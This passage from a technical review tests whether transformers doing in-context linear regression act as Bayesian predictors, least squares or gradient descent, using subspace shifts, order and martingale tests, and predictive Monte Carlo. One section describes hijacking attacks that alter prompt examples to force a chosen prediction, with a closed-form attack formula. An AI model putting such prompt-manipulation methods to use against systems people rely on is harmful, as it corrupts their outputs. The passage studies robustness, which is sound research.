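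Exact labels would make the posterior undefined here, because no vector in A fits more than 10 of them. But one can give the predictor a small noise variance and let it shrink to zero. With more than 10 examples, the posterior mean then approaches the least-squares fit within A:

û = (X_AᵀX_A)⁻¹X_AᵀX_B w

Its expected squared length is ‖w‖² × 10/(n − 11) for n above 11. On a new query, the predictor misses the whole of w and adds a spurious û, so its expected squared error is

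10 × (1 + 10/(n − 11))

At n = 40 this is about 13.4, worse than the error of 10 from always predicting zero. The table compares it with two other methods. For each prompt length, the GD step uses the best fixed matrix for training tasks in A.

| Examples | Bayesian with prior confined to A | One GD step with a learned matrix | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 35.0 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
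| 20 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 0 |
| 40 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 0 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The Bayesian error peaks sharply at around 10 examples, where the predictor has just enough freedom to fit labels that it cannot explain. The error of the single GD step has no such peak. The shape of the error curve therefore distinguishes the two methods better than the error at 40 examples, where they differ by less than 2.

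Hill and colleagues plot the transformer's error on these tasks at each prompt length but give no numerical values, and they describe it only as significantly worse than on familiar tasks. This rules out OLS and the full Gaussian prior but doesn't confirm the predicted error of 13.4 or the predicted peak. Their other tests would provide further checks. When they blended a task's components in A and B, as they had blended the inputs, the Bayesian error should have been 13.4(1 − t)². They also trained on subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions and tested on tasks from the full space, where the same derivation gives errors of about 17.2 and 8.1 at 40 examples.

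Hill and colleagues' results on familiar tasks give stronger support to a Bayesian account. In each of these networks, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace. OLS needs 20 examples, because it does not use the fact that w lies in a subspace. With 15 examples and tasks from a 10-dimensional subspace, its expected squared error is 2.5, while a predictor restricted to that subspace makes no error. The networks had evidently learned the subspace, as the pretraining-prior claim predicts. Hill and colleagues describe the levelling-off only as intuitive, but it is better evidence against OLS than the failure on unfamiliar tasks, because it occurs on prompts like those in training.

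They also measured the implied weights of a network trained in this way. The average length was 0.35 for the component in A and 0.04 for the component in B. The small component in B is consistent with a Bayesian with the confined prior, which would have none. But they do not state which tasks the prompts came from, and if these were training-like, OLS would also have found no component in B. The 0.35 is also puzzling, because a task in A has a typical length of about 3.1.

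### Tasks between two subspaces

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* supplies the missing comparison with a formula, for a 6-layer GPT-2-style network. The training tasks came from a 5-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, and the prompts had up to 150 noiseless examples. At test time the tasks came from a subspace tilted away from the original by an angle θ. For r-dimensional subspaces and label noise of variance σ², the paper proves that the error of the best single linear attention layer approaches

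r sin²θ + σ²

as prompts grow. Given enough examples, the GPT-2-style network's error matched this too. With r = 10, no noise and θ at 90 degrees, the formula gives 10, the same limit as in the table above. For r = 5 and 150 examples, the confined Bayesian has an error of about 5.2 at 90 degrees, against a limit of 5, so the two accounts are again too close to separate.

The outcome changed when each training task came from one of two orthogonal subspaces. The network also handled tasks at every angle between the two subspaces, which it had not seen in training, with errors close to zero on long prompts. The paper proves the same result for a single linear layer and extends the proof to any number of orthogonal subspaces.

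These two results are hard to reconcile with the pretraining-prior claim. A Bayesian predictor whose prior places every task in one of the two subspaces would settle on one subspace and miss the part of the weight vector outside it. At 45 degrees, its squared error would be about 2.6, half the error from always predicting zero.

The training tasks also had a tiny variance of 10⁻⁵ in every direction, which could give a Bayesian explanation for the network's success on tasks between the subspaces. With exact labels, a Bayesian predictor that included this variance in its prior would recover any task after 20 examples. But it would also have succeeded in the single-subspace experiment, where the network failed. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the variance would have failed in both experiments, so neither predictor explains both results.

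A Gaussian prior that matches only the average covariance of the training tasks explains both. This prior covers five directions when there is one subspace and all ten when there are two, including every mixture of the subspaces. The resulting predictor is linear in the labels, like ridge regression or gradient descent with a learned matrix. This agrees with the earlier results for tasks from part of the sphere.

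This result does not show that the network used the same linear predictor on familiar tasks. Panwar and colleagues found that a transformer trained on a mixture of two priors closely followed the non-linear Bayesian prediction on prompts from that mixture. Measuring how many examples the network needs on familiar tasks would settle which predictor it uses here. A Bayesian predictor given the two subspaces can identify the right one, and the task, from six exact examples, while the covariance-matching predictor needs ten.

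### Prompts altered to force a chosen answer

Unlike subspace tests, which change the data without regard to the particular network, adversarial tests search for prompts on which a given network goes wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied hijacking attacks, in which an attacker alters the inputs, labels or both in one or more examples so that the network's prediction for the query becomes a number the attacker has chosen. The tasks had 20 dimensions and 40 noiseless examples.

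They first proved that a single layer of linear attention, trained under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, gives way to a change in one example. Let W be the layer's learned matrix, x the query and g = Wx. After the attacker replaces one of the M examples with (x′, y′), the prediction is

(1/M)(y′x′ + Σ yᵢxᵢ)·g

where the sum runs over the other examples. Setting this equal to the target b gives

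y′ = (Mb − Σ yᵢxᵢ·g) / (x′·g)

This has a solution unless x′·g = 0, which has probability zero for a random input. The attacker can also keep any non-zero label and instead set the input to a suitable multiple of g.

The theorem does not limit how unusual the altered example can be. With the multiplier of 40/61, an attacker who changes the label typically needs one about 19 standard deviations from zero to move the prediction from the right answer to an unrelated one. An attacker who changes the input instead needs a vector only about four times the usual length, because it can point along the query. Both the label and the vector lie well outside the training support.

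For full transformers, Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks by gradient descent on the altered numbers. They tested 1,000 prompts on each of three networks per design, with 8 layers by default. Changing a single input could bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels usually had to change several labels. Adding layers did not make the networks consistently harder to hijack. Longer prompts helped only when the number of altered examples stayed fixed instead of growing with the prompt.

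### Why vulnerability alone proves little

Any method that is linear in the labels predicts Σ hᵢyᵢ, where the influences hᵢ depend on the inputs and the query. An attacker can move the prediction by Δ by adding Δ/hᵢ to one label. This works on OLS, ridge, GD and iterative Newton, and Anwar and colleagues make this point about OLS. An attacker's ability to hijack a transformer is therefore not evidence against the transformer running any of these methods.

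Finding that a transformer resists large changes to a label would be more informative, because it would show that the prediction is not linear in the labels, at least at that scale. The discrete-prior estimator has this kind of resistance, since its prediction always stays between the smallest and largest answers among its listed tasks.

Hijacking the 8-layer network took several labels, which is weak evidence for this, but the search may have missed attacks that use fewer. Anwar and colleagues attacked OLS in the same way and also had little success with a single label, even though an exact solution exists. They took 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. With these settings, plain gradient descent on the squared gap between the prediction and the attacker's target would close only about 40% of the gap for a label of average influence. Part of the apparent resistance of OLS therefore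 comes from the attack.

Training against the attacks gives clearer evidence. Anwar and colleagues trained an ordinary network for another 100,000 steps on attacked prompts generated during training. This made it much more resistant, and networks trained against attacks on three examples often withstood attacks on seven. Accuracy on normal prompts fell very slightly when the attacks had changed inputs, and moderately when they had changed labels. So networks with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary prompts can respond very differently to corrupted ones.

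### Do attacks transfer?

If two predictors compute the same function, an attack that works on one works equally well on the other. Anwar and colleagues used this to test whether transformers run ordinary least squares or gradient descent, and whether different transformers resemble each other. They counted an attack as transferred only if it made the second predictor output the chosen target, rather than any wrong value.

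Attacks calculated from the single-layer formula worked almost perfectly on linear layers trained in the ordinary way. On GPT-2-style networks of any depth, they caused large errors but did not produce the targeted prediction. This is good evidence that these networks do not take a single GD step, but it is not evidence against OLS, because the attacks would have failed on OLS too. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a label's influence on the prediction in OLS correlates at only about 0.69 with its influence in the single layer, so an attack tuned to one does not hit its target in the other.

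Next they tested whether attacks that altered three inputs or seven labels transferred between transformers. Attacks designed for a network with three or six layers also worked on networks of the same depth that had started from different random weights. Transfer became weaker as depth increased. Attacks also transferred between small and medium-sized networks of different depths, but few transferred between the largest networks and any others.

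Anwar and colleagues compared OLS with the transformers by measuring the squared difference between their predictions on the same altered prompts. The difference grew as the attack's target moved further from the right answer. When the attacks changed inputs, prompts designed to hijack OLS moved some of the transformers in a similar way, but prompts designed to hijack a transformer often left OLS's prediction far from the transformer's. When the attacks changed labels, they saw this asymmetry only in the networks with 12 and 16 layers, and the 16-layer network behaved oddly throughout.

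The asymmetry would be expected if a transformer computes OLS plus an error that is small on ordinary prompts and large on certain others. A search that uses the transformer can target this error directly, while one that uses only OLS has no information about it and finds it only by accident. The result therefore fits the local-approximation claim well and counts against the claim that the network applies the OLS formula to every prompt.

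Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers might implement different learning algorithms when they start from different random weights. Attacks transfer between small networks, so the test can detect a close resemblance, and the failure of attacks to transfer between large networks is meaningful. It shows that the networks' functions differ on some inputs, but the algorithms may still be the same, because noiseless training leaves a lot of freedom in how a network responds to corrupted labels.

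Suppose a prompt has two examples, both with input 1 and label 2, and a query of 1. One predictor averages the two labels and another uses only the first. Both predict 2, and both are right for every task with exact labels. If an attacker changes the second label to 4, the averaging predictor predicts 3 and the other still predicts 2.

A linear predictor is correct on every noiseless prompt with inputs X when its influences h satisfy Xᵀh = x. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 20 equations in 40 unknowns. OLS uses the shortest solution, but training on exact labels gives no reason to prefer it. Two networks could both have zero loss and use every example, yet make different predictions when a single label is altered.

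Noise in the training labels would remove most of this freedom. It adds σ²‖h‖² to the expected loss, so training favours short influence vectors and pushes different networks towards the same vectors. If attacks on labels still failed to transfer between networks trained with noise, the case that the networks use different algorithms would be much stronger.

### Queries on which two methods disagree most

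Subspace tests and hijacking attacks both use prompts far from those in training. A researcher can instead distinguish two specific estimators by choosing ordinary prompts and queries on which their predictions differ most.

For any one prompt, OLS, ridge, GD and the discrete-prior estimator all make predictions that are linear in the query x. Two of them with weights ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ therefore differ by (ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)·x, so the query of a given length that best separates them is parallel to ŵ₁ − ŵ₂.

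For ridge and OLS, this vector lies mainly along the weak directions of the inputs. In a direction with eigenvalue s, where OLS estimates some component c, the two differ by λc/(s + λ). With weights of variance 1 and noise of variance λ, c has variance 1 + λ/s, and the expected squared difference is

λ²/(s(s + λ))

At λ = 0.25, this is 0.0006 for s = 10, 0.05 for s = 1 and 0.5 for s = 0.25. Suppose a prompt in 20 dimensions has one direction with s = 0.25 and 19 with s = 10. For a random query, the squared difference between ridge and OLS averages about 0.5. For a query of typical length along the direction with s = 0.25, it averages 10.

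Standard normal inputs have no preferred direction, so a query of typical length along the weak direction is as likely as any other query of that length. The researcher can draw many prompts from the training distribution, each with about as many examples as dimensions, and keep those with the smallest eigenvalues.

The same query measures how much the network shrinks its estimate. Across many such prompts, the slope of the network's predictions against the OLS predictions gives an estimate of the factor f. At s = 0.25, the slope would be 1 for OLS, 0.50 for ridge and 0.32 for the 15 GD steps in the earlier example. A second query along a strong direction, where all three methods nearly agree, would confirm that the network can handle the prompt. The test requires a network trained on noisy labels, because the Bayesian answer without noise is OLS.

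Neither Hill and colleagues nor Anwar and colleagues searched for prompts on which two estimators disagree. The hijacking attacks come closest because they search for informative prompts, but their target is a chosen output. OLS, ridge and GD agree on the orthogonal queries that Garg and colleagues used. To run this test, the software for hijacking attacks would need only to use the squared difference between two estimators as its objective and add a penalty to keep the prompt typical of training.

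## Tests that recover the implied posterior or reorder the examples

Most of the tests so far compare a network's predictions with the mean of a posterior, but different posteriors can have the same mean. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and a single observation, the input (1, 1) with label 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior with one peak, at (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior, which makes each weight likely to be close to zero, favours weights near (1, 0) or (0, 1), which also average (0.5, 0.5). For the query (1, −1), both priors give a mean prediction of 0, but the predicted distribution for the label has one peak, at 0, under the Gaussian prior and two, near 1 and −1, under the spike-and-slab prior.

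The means agree here because the input is symmetric. Take a prior under which exactly one of the two weights is non-zero, with a standard normal value. For the input (2, 1) with an almost noiseless label of 1, its posterior mean is (0.21, 0.58), while a standard Gaussian prior gives (0.4, 0.2). In general, for Gaussian noise of variance σ²,

E[Xw | y] = y + σ²∇ log m(y)

where m(y) is the density of the labels under the prior. If the example inputs span the space, the posterior mean at every possible y determines m, and m determines the prior. Two priors can therefore share a posterior mean on some prompts but not on all of them. In practice nobody can measure a network's predictions at every y, and the improbable values of y are the ones where networks are least reliable.

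### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues recover the whole posterior by having the network generate data. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, works as follows for regression:

1. Start from a prompt and draw a new input at random.
2. Sample a label from the network's predicted distribution for that input, and add the pair to the prompt.
3. Repeat until the sequence is long, then fit OLS to all of it, including the original examples. The fitted weights are one draw from the network's implied posterior.
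4. Go back to the original prompt and repeat the whole run to get more draws.

Starting from an empty prompt gives draws from the implied prior.

The draws vary because a Bayesian predictor treats each generated label as new evidence. Suppose there is one weight with a standard normal prior, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has one example with input 1. The posterior variance is 0.20. A second example with input 1 would lower it to 0.11, so its label moves the posterior mean by a random amount with variance 0.09. Later labels move the mean less and less, and the variances of all the moves add up to 0.20. Each long run therefore settles on one value, and the values from different runs follow the original posterior distribution.

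The method needs a network that outputs a distribution, but most regression transformers output a single number. Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained two-layer transformers to give a probability for each of 256 label intervals. The tasks followed the 8-dimensional set-up of Raventós and colleagues. Each run added 56 pairs to an 8-example prompt, which kept it within the training length of 64 pairs.

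With M = 8, the draws from an empty prompt matched the list of training tasks, not the Gaussian. On familiar prompts, the draws matched the exact posterior for that list. These matches support the pretraining-prior claim at small M more directly than agreement between predictions does. GD on the prompt cannot explain the recovered prior, because an empty prompt contains no errors to reduce.

A network can match this posterior by recognising the task, without weighing partial evidence correctly. Two Gaussian tasks in 8 dimensions are typically about 4 apart. After 8 examples, the log-likelihood of the right task exceeds that of a wrong one by about 256 on average, so nearly all the posterior probability is on one task. A simpler experiment by the same group better tests whether a network weighs partial evidence correctly. The group trained a transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, with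 a uniform prior on the probability of a one. After 32 symbols with five ones, the exact posterior has mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.06, and the recovered draws followed it closely.

Aswadi and colleagues also found the task-diversity threshold and the temporary ridge-like phase in the recovered posteriors, so neither effect is an artefact of comparing only means. As M grew, the recovered posteriors moved from the discrete posterior towards the Gaussian one. With M = 32, the network's posterior first approached the Gaussian one and later the discrete one.

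The recovered priors are harder to classify at large M, because a long list of tasks resembles the Gaussian they were drawn from. Measuring the distance from each draw to the nearest listed task would help. With 56 generated pairs, the OLS fit is off by about 0.2. Even with 2¹⁶ tasks, a new Gaussian vector is typically about 0.9 from the nearest one. If the network were still generating labels from its list, most draws would be much closer than that to a listed task.

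### A posterior that matches neither reference

On unfamiliar prompts with M = 8, the recovered posterior matched neither the discrete posterior nor the Gaussian one. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have a different posterior on such prompts, as the local-approximation claim would allow. Or its generated sequences may break the conditions that predictive Monte Carlo requires, in which case the draws do not come from any posterior. They cannot tell which is right without checking those conditions, and no computationally practical check exists for trained networks. They did not need one on familiar prompts, because the draws agreed with a known answer.

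The finite length of the runs could also contribute. Suppose a network follows the discrete-prior estimator exactly and settles on a listed task v, although the prompt came from a new task w. The final fit then combines 8 examples from w with 56 from v, so on average it lies an eighth of the way from v to w. With 8 listed tasks, this shift would typically be about 0.3, which is visible but too small to explain a large mismatch. Fitting only the generated pairs would remove this shift.

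### Exchangeability and the martingale property

The conditions for predictive Monte Carlo are also tests of the Bayesian account. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if reordering them does not change its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when its examples are independent given some random task. A Bayesian predictor that treats examples as independent given the task must therefore ignore their order, so reordering the examples tests the Bayesian account without any assumption about the prior over tasks.

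Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a weaker condition, the martingale property, which requires that generating extra examples before predicting leaves the predicted distribution unchanged on average. The generated examples carry no information from outside the network, so they should not systematically shift its predictions.

Some non-Bayesian methods pass one of these tests and fail the other. The table covers only average predictions when each method generates labels centred on its own current prediction.

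| Predictor | Ignores the order of the examples | Average prediction survives generated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-prior estimator | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge | Yes | Yes |
| OLS | Yes | Yes |
| Full-batch GD, stopped early | Yes | No |
| One-pass online GD | No | Yes |

The estimate from online GD depends on the order of the examples. Suppose every input is 1, the step size is 0.5, and the estimate starts at 0. Labels of 2 and then 4 move the estimate to 1 and then to 2.5, while the reverse order moves it to 2 and leaves it there. But when the method generates its own labels, each label equals the current prediction on average, so the average update is zero.

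Full-batch GD uses all the examples at every step, so their order does not matter, but stopping early makes its predictions drift as generated examples are added. Suppose again that every input is 1 and that the shrinkage factor stays at 0.79 however long the prompt is. Each generated label then averages 0.79 times the mean of the labels before it, which lowers the mean and so the next prediction. After 16 real examples and 56 generated ones, the average prediction has fallen by 27%. Ridge avoids this drift because its factor, n/(n + λ), rises enough to cancel the fall in the mean. A martingale test could therefore separate ridge from early-stopped GD without access to the network's layers.

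Testing the spread of the predictions as well as their mean would also detect OLS with a fixed noise variance. Each generated label randomly shifts the OLS estimate, so later predictions vary more than the fixed variance allows. A Bayesian predictor includes this uncertainty from the start.

Aswadi and colleagues review martingale checks on TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to make predictions for new ones, but they did not run such checks on their own regression networks. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property. Ng and colleagues found that it also fails a weaker condition, which only requires the drift to die out. The posteriors Ng and colleagues recovered were still stable, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, so a recovered posterior can be useful even when the model fails these conditions.

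### Order tests on trained networks

For squared error, the results of an order test have a simple interpretation. Let f be the network's prediction for one ordering of a prompt, f̄ its average over orderings, and b the prediction of any method that ignores order. Then, averaging over orderings,

E[(f − b)²] = (f̄ − b)² + Var(f)

The variance across orderings is therefore a lower bound on the network's mean squared distance from each of ridge, OLS, full-batch GD and the discrete-prior estimator. A large variance is evidence against all four, but a small one doesn't help distinguish between them.

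A transformer's predictions can depend on the order of the examples because of its causal mask. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analysed a linear attention network with weights set by hand to perform gradient descent. If all the examples can attend to each other, the network converges to the least-squares solution as layers are added. With a causal mask, it converges to the result of one pass of online gradient descent in which each update fits the latest example exactly.

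They also trained ordinary 24-layer softmax transformers on noiseless prompts with 40 examples in 16 dimensions. The squared error was 0.016 with a causal mask and 0.0025 without one. When all layers shared weights, the errors were 0.19 with the mask and 0.0086 without it. Online GD would have an error of about 0.40, because each example removes on average a sixteenth of the remaining squared error, so 40 examples leave 7.6% of it. The causal network with separate weights in each layer had an error 25 times lower than that, so the mask made it less accurate without reducing it to online GD.

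Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, trained a GPT-2 transformer on linear functions and, for each prompt, searched for the order of examples that gave the largest error. They report squared error divided by the number of dimensions.

| Examples | Ordinary training, average order | Ordinary training, worst order | Adversarial training, average order | Adversarial training, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
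| 3 | 1.45 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

The ordinary network depended strongly on order, but it is a poor test case. With standard normal inputs and weights, always predicting zero would score about 1 on this measure, and the network did worse than that even in an average order. Part of the rise in the worst-order error comes from having more orders to choose from, 120 for five examples against 6 for three. In adversarial training, a second network generated difficult orders and the main network trained on them. This greatly reduced the dependence on order, so the causal mask does not necessarily cause a large order effect.

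Networks that predict well seem to depend much less on order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a causal transformer on logistic regression, with yes-or-no labels and 10 orderings of each 20-example prompt. The predicted probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the exact Bayesian ones. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) reports relatively low average sensitivity to order for causal transformers trained to predict smooth random functions of one input. Given these results, order dependence is weak evidence against the claim that well-trained networks approximate a Bayesian predictor, though it still rules out an exact match.

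Position encodings are another source of order dependence. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trained small transformers on random binary sequences. Without position encodings, the variance across orderings was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, breaks exchangeability. This is too general, because their network averages over positions and ignores order when it has no encodings, while the causal network in Ding and colleagues' proof depends on order even without them. Also, when the architecture guarantees that order won't matter, passing an order test is not evidence of Bayesian inference.

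### Order and martingale tests on language models

Falck and colleagues ran martingale tests on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all now several generations old. The prompts listed independent random values, and the models generated more. Given 50 binary values, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. With Gaussian values, most models failed even on short runs.

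Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also point out that small departures from Bayesian behaviour accumulate over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of departing at each generated value, about 22% of runs of 25 values contain at least one departure, and 63% of runs of 100 do. Failures on long runs are therefore weaker evidence than the failures on short Gaussian runs.

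Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used order dependence as evidence against the gradient descent (GD) account. They gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in 10 different orders, and its output varied much more than when they fine-tuned the model on the same items with GD. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that this mismatch concerns full-batch GD and that applying GD to one example at a time easily reduces it. That answers the theoretical argument, but Shen and colleagues had also fine-tuned with two optimisers that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the model's in-context predictions were still more sensitive to order than its predictions after either kind of fine-tuning.

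This order dependence counts equally against an exact Bayesian predictor, so it cannot favour the Bayesian account over full-batch GD. It is also weak evidence about in-context regression. Shen and colleagues argue that results from transformers trained on regression prompts do not carry over to language models trained on ordinary text, and results from language models may not carry over to those transformers either.

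Chlon and colleagues accept that order dependence rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that what matters is how much it adds to the loss. They prove a counterpart of the identity above for log loss, which is used to train language models. A model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor equals the excess loss of its order-averaged prediction plus a non-negative term for using a single order. In their small networks for binary sequences, the order-averaged prediction's loss was about 0.002 bits per symbol higher than a standard Bayesian predictor's, and the loss for the worst order they sampled was between 0.005 and 0.010 higher.

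They also tested linear regression on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, writing the inputs and labels as numbers and recording the model's next-digit probabilities. With 4 examples and one input variable, the model's distribution was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian one and 1.43 bits from a normal distribution centred on the OLS prediction. With 16 examples, the distances fell to 0.47 and 0.63 bits.

This comparison does not rule out least squares. The OLS distribution used a fixed noise variance and left out the uncertainty in the fitted weights, which a standard least-squares prediction interval includes:

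σ²(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

This is also the Bayesian predictive variance under a flat prior. The comparison therefore shows that the model's uncertainty varies with the query, which both accounts allow. A distance of 0.77 bits is also much too large for a close match with the Bayesian distribution.

### Networks trained to output a posterior

Predictive Monte Carlo recovers a posterior from a network trained only to predict labels. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to produce posterior samples directly. They drew hidden variables from a prior, generated a dataset from them, and trained the network on many such pairs, without using the true posterior. The trained network produces a sample through flow matching, which moves random noise step by step towards a plausible value of the hidden variables, given the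 dataset.

They applied the method to generalised linear models, which include linear regression, and to models with hidden groups or factors. The samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard and much slower method for sampling posteriors, and better than those from several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior.

These results are evidence against the idea that transformers can produce only point estimates from a prompt. They do not show that a network trained on labels alone represents a posterior, because the training objectives reward different things. Squared error rewards only the posterior mean of the next label. Log loss rewards the full distribution of each label, and over a long enough sequence those distributions determine a posterior over tasks. Flow matching rewards accurate samples of the hidden variables. Training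 two networks of the same size on the same regression tasks, one with log loss and one with flow matching, would show how much of the posterior a network learns from predicting labels.
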